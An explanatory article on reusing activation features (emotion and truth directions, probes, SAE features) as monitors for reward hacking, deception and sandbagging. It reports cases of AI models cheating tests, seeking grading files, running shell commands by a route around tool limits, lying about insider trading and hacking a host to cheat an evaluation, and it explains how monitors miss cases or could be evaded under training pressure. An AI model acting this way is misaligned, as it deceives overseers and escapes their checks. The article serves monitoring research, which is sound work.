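# Reusing internal features of AI models as monitors for a different risk

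## What it means to reuse an internal feature as a monitor

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track concepts that people recognise, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a character in a story is afraid. Researchers usually find such a pattern while studying that concept for its own sake. Reusing it as a monitor means watching the same pattern while the model does other work, as a warning of a different problem, such as lying, cheating on a task, or *misalignment* (pursuing aims that the developers did not intend).

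*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) gives one example. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories whose characters felt particular emotions, fed the stories back through the model, and extracted the internal pattern that went with each emotion. It then tracked the pattern for "desperate" while the model worked on a programming task with no honest solution. The pattern was weak at the first attempt, strengthened after each failure, and peaked when the model considered *reward hacking*, in this case using a trick to pass the tests without solving the problem. Although the pattern came from fiction and was not built to recognise reward hacking, Anthropic suggested that developers could watch for such spikes as an early warning. This remains a suggestion because the post follows the pattern through only a few sessions and reports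 no rate of missed cases or false alarms.

### Features and scores

A model does its calculations in a stack of layers. An *activation* is the list of numbers it computes at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a person learns nothing from looking at the raw list. An *internal feature* is anything readable in the activations that tracks a concept, such as a direction, a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature.

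A *direction* is a vector with as many entries as the activation. It turns an activation into a single score:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the direction, and w·h is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount. If w has length 1, w·h is the projection of the activation on the direction, or how far the activation extends along it.

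Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Over many stories about desperate characters the average activation is (3, 2), and over other stories it is (1.4, 0.8). The difference between the averages is (1.6, 1.2), and scaling it to length 1 gives w = (0.8, 0.6). Setting b = −2.6 puts zero halfway between the two groups, so the average for desperate stories scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 − 2.6 = 1 and the average for other stories scores −1. If the model's activation at some token is (2.9, 1.3) while it writes code, the score is 2.32 + 0.78 − 2.6 = 0.5, which is on the desperate side. An activation of (2.3, 2.1) would also score 0.5, because the difference between the two activations is at right angles to w. Since the score reduces an activation to one number, quite different states of the model can produce the same score.

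A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to recognise a concept. Most probes are linear and use the same formula, but their w and b come from a training procedure that adjusts them until the scores separate labelled examples as well as possible.

A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, to the running total that the model's layers pass along (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Neurons are already part of the model, and a researcher who wants a detector can read the passages that make each one fire most strongly and pick a suitable neuron, with no training and no labels. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

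A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction. For any given token, nearly all the coefficients a are zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are active. The coefficient serves as the score. As with neurons, researchers name a feature by reading text on which it is active, so the name is an inference from the passages they read. "Desperate" describes what a pattern tracked in a set of stories. We don't know what else the pattern tracks, and this causes much of the trouble with reuse.

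Researchers can test whether a feature affects behaviour by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Anthropic found that steering with the "desperate" direction made Claude cheat more often. This is good evidence that the direction is related to cheating, but weaker evidence that it would work as a monitor, because a model may also cheat for reasons that don't change its activations along that direction.

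### Measuring transfer

The *source task* is what researchers were studying when they first found the feature, here emotion in stories. The *target risk* is the different behaviour the feature is reused to flag, here cheating on coding tasks. *Transfer* is how well the feature separates cases that show the target risk from cases that don't.

The ten coding sessions below are invented. The score is the highest value of s that the "desperate" direction reached in each session.

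| Session | Score | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | cheated |
| B | 1.7 | honest |
| C | 1.4 | cheated |
| D | 0.9 | cheated |
| E | 0.6 | honest |
| F | 0.3 | honest |
| G | 0.1 | honest |
| H | −0.2 | cheated |
| I | −0.5 | honest |
| J | −0.8 | honest |

The usual measure of transfer is *AUROC*, the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Four cheating sessions and six honest ones make 24 pairs. Session A outscores all six honest sessions, C and D outscore five each, and H outscores two. The cheating session therefore scores higher in 18 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

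An alarm also needs a *threshold*, the score above which it goes off. With the threshold at 0.8, the monitor flags sessions A, B, C and D. It catches three of the four cheats, so its *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of bad cases it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the six honest sessions, so its *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of good cases it flags, is about 17%. That honest session is B, where perhaps the model struggled for an hour and then solved the problem properly. The monitor misses session H, where the model cheated calmly.

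Lowering the threshold to zero, the halfway point from the stories, catches the same three cheats but flags four of the six honest sessions, an FPR of 67%. Raising it to 2 eliminates the false alarms but misses two of the three cheats. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because it depends only on the order of the scores. You therefore can't infer much from a good AUROC about how the monitor will behave at a particular threshold.

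### Three kinds of monitor

Papers on activation monitoring use similar words for different things, so it helps to check what data went into the monitor behind any published number.

Researchers train a *purpose-built* probe on examples of the target risk. To detect cheating at code, they collect sessions with and without cheating and fit w and b to tell them apart. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes of this kind and described them in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). These probes target the same misconduct as the "desperate" direction would, but their success doesn't show whether a feature from stories can detect it.

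McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) give a less obvious example of a purpose-built probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. The training data were synthetic, written by another model, while the test sets included real medical records and conversations about mental health. This was a demanding test of generalisation, but the probes were still purpose-built because they were trained and tested on the same concept, "high stakes". A reused feature has to generalise to a different concept as well as to different data.

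*Unchanged reuse* means applying a feature or probe from the source task to the target risk without changing it or its threshold. This method uses no data from the target risk. In the example, it is the alarm set at zero.

*Adapted reuse* keeps the source feature but uses a little information from the target to adjust the monitor. Often only the threshold changes. For example, a researcher might look at a few coding sessions and raise it from 0 to 0.8. This can greatly change the false alarm rate, as it did above, but it cannot improve the ranking. Using the same sessions to set the threshold and measure the result, as in the table, also makes the monitor look better than it is. Researchers may instead refit the direction on some target examples, which can improve the ranking too. The more examples they add, the closer the result comes to a purpose-built probe.

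McKenzie and colleagues further trained their synthetic-data probe on samples from the setting where it would be used, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 samples improved it significantly. When samples were few, probes trained on the new samples alone did much worse than probes that had started from the synthetic data. Studies of adapted reuse need the same comparison. If a truth direction adapted with 32 examples of deception detects deception well, the examples alone may explain the result, and the only way to tell is to train a probe on just those examples.

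Reusing a *feature* means giving an old detector a new target. This is narrower than "reusing activations", which McKenzie and colleagues use to mean that their probe reads numbers the model has computed anyway, as every activation monitor does.

### Why anyone reuses features

A purpose-built probe is usually the better detector when good examples of the target risk exist, but often they don't. Serious misconduct is rare in deployed models, so researchers write scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, or deliberately train a model to misbehave. A probe trained on these cases may learn to detect signs that a case was staged rather than signs of misconduct. By contrast, anyone can generate thousands of examples for the source tasks, such as true and false sentences or stories about desperate people.

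Other risks have no training set because nobody has thought of them. Goodfire recounts an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Probably nobody had labelled examples of this behaviour. A general feature is attractive for such risks. Anthropic argued that since desperation could arise in many situations, watching for it might work better than watching for specific bad behaviours. But a feature this general can also be active when nothing is wrong. In Anthropic's post, the "desperate" direction was also active when Claude was merely running low on its token budget.

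Reading activations also takes very little compute. One linear score on Llama-3.3-70B takes 8,192 multiplications per token, whereas running a second model of that size as a monitor takes about 70 billion. McKenzie and colleagues estimate a roughly millionfold saving over language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Any linear monitor has this advantage, whether purpose-built or reused. Reuse also saves the work of collecting target data, and watching twenty old features instead of one adds almost no compute.

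Demand for such monitors has grown because the main alternative is getting weaker. Usually, one advanced model checks another's actions and *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere recommended this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might prove fragile.

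By December 2026 there was evidence that monitoring models through their written reasoning was fragile. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards near-term safety work, including monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concluded that this made methods that inspect activations directly more urgent. In the same week, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had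 expected.

There is also direct evidence that activations can contain information missing from the model's text. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations into plain language and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its text.

None of this shows that reused features are the right answer. Lindsey's argument supports reading activations in general. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. This is especially true of features reused to monitor a different risk.

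### Three tests for a reused feature

The first requirement for a reused feature is transfer, which means it should separate good from bad cases of the target risk clearly better than guessing. It should also beat simple alternatives such as a keyword search. If a probe built for the target risk exists, the gap between the two shows how much performance is lost by reusing the feature.

A feature can rank cases well and still be a poor alarm, so false alarms need a separate test. The purpose-built probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the data used to develop them. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues judged this performance too weak for an alarm that acts on users directly, but useful for a first filter that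 passes cases on for closer inspection. The share of alarms that are real also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the bad behaviour is in the monitored traffic.

The last test is whether the monitor still works after further training. Developers keep training their models, and a direction found in March may no longer represent the same thing in June. The harder case is *training pressure*, any training signal that rewards the model for a lower score on the monitor. If a developer penalises every spike in the "desperate" direction, the model may learn to cheat less, or it may learn to cheat with a low score, as in session H. The monitor's readings would look equally good either way.

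## How a found feature becomes an alarm

The invented coding sessions skipped several decisions by giving each session one score, the highest value that the "desperate" direction reached in it. A real session can run to tens of thousands of tokens, each with an activation at every layer. Whoever builds the monitor has to choose which tokens and layers to read, how to combine the readings into a score, how high a score should raise the alarm, and what to do with a flagged session. A poor choice at any of these steps can ruin the monitor even if the feature is good.

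### Choosing the feature

A researcher who already has a direction can go straight to choosing the layer and tokens, but one who starts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) must first pick from a very large dictionary of features. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

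The quickest way to choose a feature is to search the features' names, which a language model usually writes, but this can go badly wrong. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game that led models to lie, and checks which features were active in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features named "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most of the deceptive examples. Only "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably, and someone choosing by name would probably have picked the other three.

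Some feature labels are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that separated Italian entries from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A safer method uses *contrastive pairs*, which are texts that differ in the concept and as little as possible in anything else. The researcher runs both halves of every pair through the model and computes, for each feature,

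gap = | average activation with the concept − average activation without it |

and keeps the features with the largest gaps. Kantamneni and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing ranked features by this same formula. One weakness is that features differ in scale. As Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out, the ranking may prefer a strongly active feature that separates the texts poorly to a faint one that separates them well.

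The larger problem is that a feature can rank highly by tracking any difference between the two sets of texts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for features that told harmful requests from harmless ones, and one of the best tracked question marks, because their harmless set contained questions while their harmful set contained only instructions. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that told ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

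Even a correctly named feature can miss some instances of the concept it is named for. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for mentions of living rooms that scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on the same sentences translated into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. Since a feature can fail on a translation of its own concept, it may not carry over to a different kind of behaviour.

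### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Probes tend to work best in the middle of the model or somewhat later. Tillman and Mossing got the best results about 75% of the way through GPT-4o. Smith et al. and Kantamneni et al. both settled on layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B. These teams could compare layers because they had labelled examples of what they wanted to detect. Someone reusing a feature usually inherits the layer that worked best for the source task, which may not be the best one for the target risk. An SAE leaves even less choice, because its features exist only at the layer it was trained on.

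The format of the text matters too. Text given to chat models contains markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. In a 2024 Anthropic note, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that the SAE and the classifier both had to use these markers if the language model was trained with them. Smith and colleagues started with SAEs that had not been trained on Gemma's own chat replies. Training them further on such replies closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and an ordinary linear probe.

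The designer also has to choose which tokens the monitor reads. A coding transcript contains the user's request, the files the model reads, its reasoning and its commands, and a feature can spike on any of them. If the monitor reads only tokens the model wrote, a file that mentions hacking won't set it off directly. But the monitor will also miss whatever the model represents while reading the request, which for some concepts is the most informative moment. Smith and colleagues detected harmful intent about as well from one token, the marker that closes the user's turn, as from the whole prompt. They think the model gathers the relevant information there.

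Tillman and Mossing created such a gathering point by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and reading the activation at the final token. Of the methods they tried, this generally needed the fewest labelled examples. But it requires another run of the model for every transcript, which loses part of the savings in compute. They add that the question could prompt a model inclined to hide its misbehaviour to do so, a risk that a monitor avoids by reading only the original activations.

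### From token scores to one score

The monitor now has a score for every token and must combine them into one score for the transcript. Here are five token scores from each of two invented transcripts, one where the feature spikes once and one where it stays moderately active throughout.

| Transcript | Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
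| Steady | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The spike transcript ranks higher by maximum score, while the steady one ranks higher by mean or last-token score. If the spike marks the moment the model decides to cheat, only the maximum ranks the two correctly. If the spike comes from one odd word and the steady score reflects a prolonged problem, the mean works better.

The difference is much larger in long transcripts. In a transcript of 10,000 tokens, a single score of 3.0 adds only 0.0003 to the mean, so the mean misses brief misconduct in a long session. The maximum produces more false alarms as transcripts get longer, because every extra token is another chance of a stray high score. Suppose each ordinary token has one chance in 100,000 of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless transcript of 1,000 tokens then sets off the alarm about 1% of the time,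 and one of 100,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Reading only the last token avoids both problems, but it works only if the end of the text reflects what happened earlier, and a long coding session may end with just a polite summary.

Weighted averages offer a compromise between the maximum and the mean. A *softmax* average weights each token in proportion to e^s, where s is its score, so high scores count for more. It gives the spike transcript 2.47, much closer to its maximum than to its mean, and the steady one 1.12, barely above its mean. The spike transcript therefore ranks higher, as it does with the maximum. An *attention probe* learns the weights instead, but this requires labelled examples of the target risk, which people who reuse features usually lack.

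With the maximum, it also matters whether the researcher takes it before or after projecting the activations onto the direction. With the direction w = (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier example and no constant, two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.8 and 0.6, so the maximum score is 0.8. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives (1, 1), which scores 1.4, even though the model never had that activation at any token. The mean gives the same score in either order.

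Tillman and Mossing found that taking each coordinate's maximum over the text was crucial for probes on SAE features but made probes on raw activations worse. An SAE feature is supposed to stand for something by itself, so its highest value in a text is meaningful, while the highest value of a single raw activation coordinate usually isn't. For the sentiment of film reviews, however, the last token worked better than the maximum even with SAE features, probably because most of the information had collected there.

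If researchers found a direction by averaging over whole stories and then reuse it to monitor a coding session, its scores on single tokens will vary more than the story averages did. A threshold set on those averages therefore means little when applied to the highest token score in the session.

### Setting the threshold

The usual remedy is to set the threshold using a *calibration set*, which consists of transcripts from the monitored setting that are presumably mostly normal. The researcher scores them in the same way and picks a percentile of the scores as the threshold. With 2,000 transcripts, about 20 score above the 99th percentile. This is adapted reuse, but it needs no examples of misconduct.

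A percentile measures how unusual a score is, not how bad the behaviour is. If the model cheated in 5% of the calibration transcripts, and these had the highest scores, a threshold at the 99th percentile would miss four fifths of them. A small calibration set makes the threshold unstable, because with 100 transcripts it depends on the top one or two. Short chats are a poor calibration set for long agent sessions, for the reason given above. The number of flags a percentile rule produces depends on the volume of traffic and the number of features, which the discussion of deployment covers.

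A feature's normal level can also differ between kinds of task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes models trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. In one of them, an SAE feature labelled as the assistant acknowledging potentially incorrect information was significantly more active on test questions than in ordinary chat. By itself, this could just mean that test questions are hard. The evidence was stronger because the feature was less active in the same model when a password turned the sandbagging off, and in the original Llama model. A developer monitoring a new model has no version known not to sandbag for comparison. Even with this evidence, the team was largely divided over how useful SAEs would have been to the auditors.

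Tuning a monitor by AUROC and setting the threshold afterwards is also risky. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained purpose-built spam probes on a few spam emails and either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750 of them. On text messages, using the larger set of ordinary emails raised the AUROC by 0.012 on average, but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by about three percentage points. The ranking improved slightly overall but got worse among the highest-scoring messages, the only part of the ranking that affects an alarm with such a strict threshold.

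### Filtering the flags and reviewing them

A feature for deception may be active when the model deceives someone, but also when it summarises a spy novel or reads a paper on fraud. Probes built to detect deception have the same problem. Linear probes for deception in Llama-3.3-70B reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that they partly fire on scenarios about deception. Each flag therefore needs review, and when there are thousands, a language model usually has to do the first review.

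This filter can undo the benefit of reading activations. Activations are most valuable when the text looks innocent, but a filter that requires visible evidence in the text will discard the flags raised in those cases. Discarding whole groups of transcripts, such as all fiction, is even riskier because it may remove a real plan that a model worked out under cover of a story.

People then review the remaining flagged transcripts. They also see the feature's name, and a name like "deception" can make an ordinary workaround look sinister. Because they see only flagged transcripts, they cannot tell how many cases of misconduct the monitor missed. To estimate that, they would have to review a random sample of unflagged transcripts, and the sample must be large if misconduct is rare.

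Cases confirmed in review can be used to train a purpose-built probe, which can work better than the original alarm. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well such probes work when trained on only a few bad examples. With one to ten bad examples, adding many normal ones instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 on spam emails and by 0.055 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models into contradicting what they believe. Doubling the amount of spam with examples written by another language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Expanding the set tenfold or twentyfold this way made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the writing model's style. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a language model, and a new kind of misconduct may need more examples.

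### The pipeline for Claude Mythos Preview

The fullest public account of such a procedure is in the system card, a report on capabilities and risks, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic monitored *post-training*, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and in particular *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

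Its researchers first trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the layers, on an intermediate version of the model. They listed concepts in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for the concepts and used them to identify matching features. The researchers added other features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

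The researchers then sampled transcripts periodically during post-training, recorded each feature's maximum activation in each transcript, and flagged transcripts where that maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. They filtered the rest for notable or worrying behaviour and read the most worrying clusters themselves.

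Anthropic published three of the episodes found this way. In one, the model searched the file system for anything related to how its task would be scored, and eventually found files with the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search.

In another case, the model had a task in a web browser and concluded that its tools were not enough. It looked for a way to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), opened the computer's application finder, and ran them from there. The active features were "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass".

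In the remaining episode, the model was asked to make a code change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug in the training scenario, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered doing this, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic accepted the result as a valid solution but worried that, if the model internally represented the workaround as wrong, rewarding it might teach the model to ignore implied restrictions elsewhere.

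This last episode is the clearest case of reuse, because a feature named after an emotion flagged a workaround in code. It also shows why a hit rate would be hard to calculate. Reviewers could disagree about whether the flag was a success or a false alarm, since nobody had forbidden the model to empty the files and the missing tool was an accident. In the first two episodes, the search for grading files and the shell commands were visible in the transcript, so a language model reading it might also have caught both. Anthropic does not report whether one did.

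The system card presents these episodes as case studies, chosen from many more. It gives no detection rate and doesn't report how many transcripts the pipeline sampled, flagged or discarded. The case studies are therefore good evidence that the procedure can find things worth reading during the training of a leading model, but they don't show how much it misses. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline had exposed, but never used the feature activations directly as a training signal. In a separate study, it also applied SAE features and emotion directions to the model's destructive actions. Anthropic has continued this kind of monitoring, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) has a section on automated monitoring of internal activations, which covers awareness of misbehaviour that the model does not put into words.

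### Directions, SAE features and neurons

The same pipeline could have used raw directions or single neurons. Someone has to find a direction using suitable examples before it can be used, whereas an SAE supplies many candidate features in advance, including some for concepts that nobody thought to collect examples of. Training the SAE is expensive, but reading one of its features afterward can take about as much computation as reading one direction, provided the SAE computes each feature independently. Neurons don't require this training, though Bricken and colleagues considered them less interpretable and less specific than SAE features.

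Bricken and colleagues made an early comparison of SAE features and raw activations for classifying prompts about biological weapons, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts. When the classifiers used the maximum value of each feature or activation over the prompt, SAE features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on synthetic test sets, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. The SAE's best result came on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as strings of characters, where its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

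The SAE classifier also exposed a flaw in the training data. It treated a feature for academic formatting instructions as a sign of harmlessness, because such instructions mostly appeared in harmless prompts. When Bricken and colleagues appended requests for things like an abstract and keywords to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labeled almost all of them harmless. The classifier on raw activations had learned the same misleading correlation and also made this mistake, but the cause would have been much harder to notice without named features.

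Larger comparisons in 2025 were unfavorable to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods improved results on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average result when training data were plentiful, and gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or one class was rare. SAE probes also showed no benefit in a direct comparison with ordinary probes on mislabelled data.

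They also found that much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes in earlier results had come from reading more tokens. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes took the maximum over the whole text and the standard methods still read one token. It fell to 8.7% once the standard methods included attention probes, which can also use the whole text.

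Smith and colleagues tested how well probes perform on unfamiliar data, which matters most for reuse. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets with new *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature generally did worse. Combinations of about 20 features fitted the training data well, but their performance dropped more on the new data than the linear probe's did. The team had expected the opposite, and this result, together with other negative results, led them to give SAE research a lower priority. If anything, the comparison favored the linear probe, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove false clues, such as the question marks, before training it.

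An SAE only approximates the activation, and the information it leaves out seems to be part of the problem. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered AUROC by only about 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data. Testing the SAE only on familiar examples would have missed the larger drop.

Tillman and Mossing reported better results for SAE probes. On GPT-4o, SAE probes that took the maximum over the text generally beat raw probes that read the last token, on tasks such as detecting violence, harassment and false answers. The comparison did not include attention probes, which had removed much of the SAE probes' lead in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The SAE probes also generalised worse than the raw probes in two of four tests on a different language or format.

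Later work has mostly found the same gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known, so bad labels can't explain the gap. Linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases caught, and 1 is perfect.) *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that SAE features were generally as good as raw activations or slightly worse for detecting lies told by Gemma 2 27B, except in some tests where the model was under pressure to cause harm.

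Almost all these numbers come from probes built with labelled examples of the target, which were used to choose or weight the SAE features. When such labels are available, a linear probe on raw activations should be the default. The results are less directly relevant to someone who needs a feature for guilt but has no labels, because they can't train a linear probe. They are still a reason to prefer a raw direction when one exists for the concept, especially if the monitored traffic will differ from the source data.

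There is less evidence on neurons, beyond Shone and Dunlap's finding that they usually perform worse than trained classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographical knowledge, so SAEs aren't always an improvement. SAE features and neurons can also be used together. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), a probe on SAE features was less accurate than one on raw activations but better at identifying the neurons involved.

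That suggests using a raw direction to raise the alarm and SAE features to help a reviewer understand it. This works only if both detect the same thing. In an experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the SAE's reconstruction preserved 26% of a raw probe's margin, a measure of how decisively the probe classified. Removing the 50 SAE features that best accounted for the probe's output changed 32.7% of its decisions on reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the originals. A reviewer who looked up those features to find out why the raw probe had raised an alarm would have been reading about features that hardly affected its decisions.

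## Truth directions reused to detect deception

A direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones could help detect deception. Researchers can fit such a direction by running sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" through the model. When the model later gives a user a statement that it internally represents as false, its activations might fall on the false side of that direction, however convincing the text is.

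### From false statements to lies

A truth direction can detect deception only if the model represents a sentence as false while writing it, and does so along the same direction in a long conversation as in a standalone sentence about Paris. The deception also has to contain a false statement, which it often doesn't. In each invented case below, a model working on a program writes the same sentence.

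| What the model did | What it wrote | Literally true? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the test results | "All the tests pass" | No | No |
| Saw three tests fail | "All the tests pass" | No | Yes |
| Deleted the three failing tests | "All the tests pass" | Yes | Yes |
| Wrote a story about a dishonest engineer | "All the tests pass," she said | No | No |

An ideal truth direction, one that tracks exactly what the model takes to be true, would flag the model that saw the failures and correctly not flag the one that misread the results. But it would miss the deception in the case of the deleted tests, because that report is true, and it might raise a false alarm over the story.

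A real truth direction may fall short of this ideal by tracking which claims are generally accepted instead of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes the same distinction for behaviour, separating accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether it says what it believes). Many earlier tests of honesty had measured accuracy instead. When MASK measured the two separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

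Reused truth directions have had their clearest success on models that learned to say false things during ordinary commercial development. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Chinese Qwen3 models that often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. Linear probes trained on unrelated truthfulness data detected the false answers about as accurately as the models did when classifying their own answers, and used less compute. The models' self-classification came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model.

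This fully counts as reuse because the probes had learned nothing about censorship. It is also a favourable case, because the falsehoods were plain claims about documented history, which a monitor with knowledge of that history can catch from the text. The probes only had to detect that an answer was false, not whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

Other truth probes have failed on much simpler material. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that Levinstein and Herrmann found a 2023 probe misclassified negated versions of its own training sentences. They also cite Levy's 2024 finding that a widely used honesty direction caught most lies but flagged much else. The direction seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

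### Probes trained on dishonest instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research tried to detect a model's intention to deceive rather than the falsehood of its statements. Theirs is the best-known test of a deception probe, and most later studies start from it.

One of the researchers' two training sets pairs simple facts with opposite instructions. The model is told either "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers then write the same start to the model's reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the", and stop before the text shows whether the whale will be called the largest mammal or the smallest. Any difference between the two activations therefore comes from the instruction.

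The probe is a logistic regression. It converts the score s of each activation into a probability that the instruction was the deceptive one,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

and training fits these probabilities to the labels. At test time, the score for a reply is the mean of its token scores. The other training set contains replies to simple role-playing scenarios, some honest and some deceptive.

The probes were trained on a model following an instruction to be deceptive about whales, so strictly speaking the result is not a truth direction. The target risk, deception that nobody asked for, is so similar to this source task that the probes are nearly purpose-built, much like the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues. A direction fitted only to true and false sentences would probably do worse, because its source task is less similar to the target risk.

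Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic settings. In one, the model acts as a trading bot, receives an inside tip, and trades on it against company policy. Its manager then asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test datasets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

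The researchers called the approach promising but judged its performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". One reason for caution is that they measured the false positive rate on chat unrelated to deception. Fiction, role-play and honest answers to awkward questions are more likely than such chat to set off the probe.

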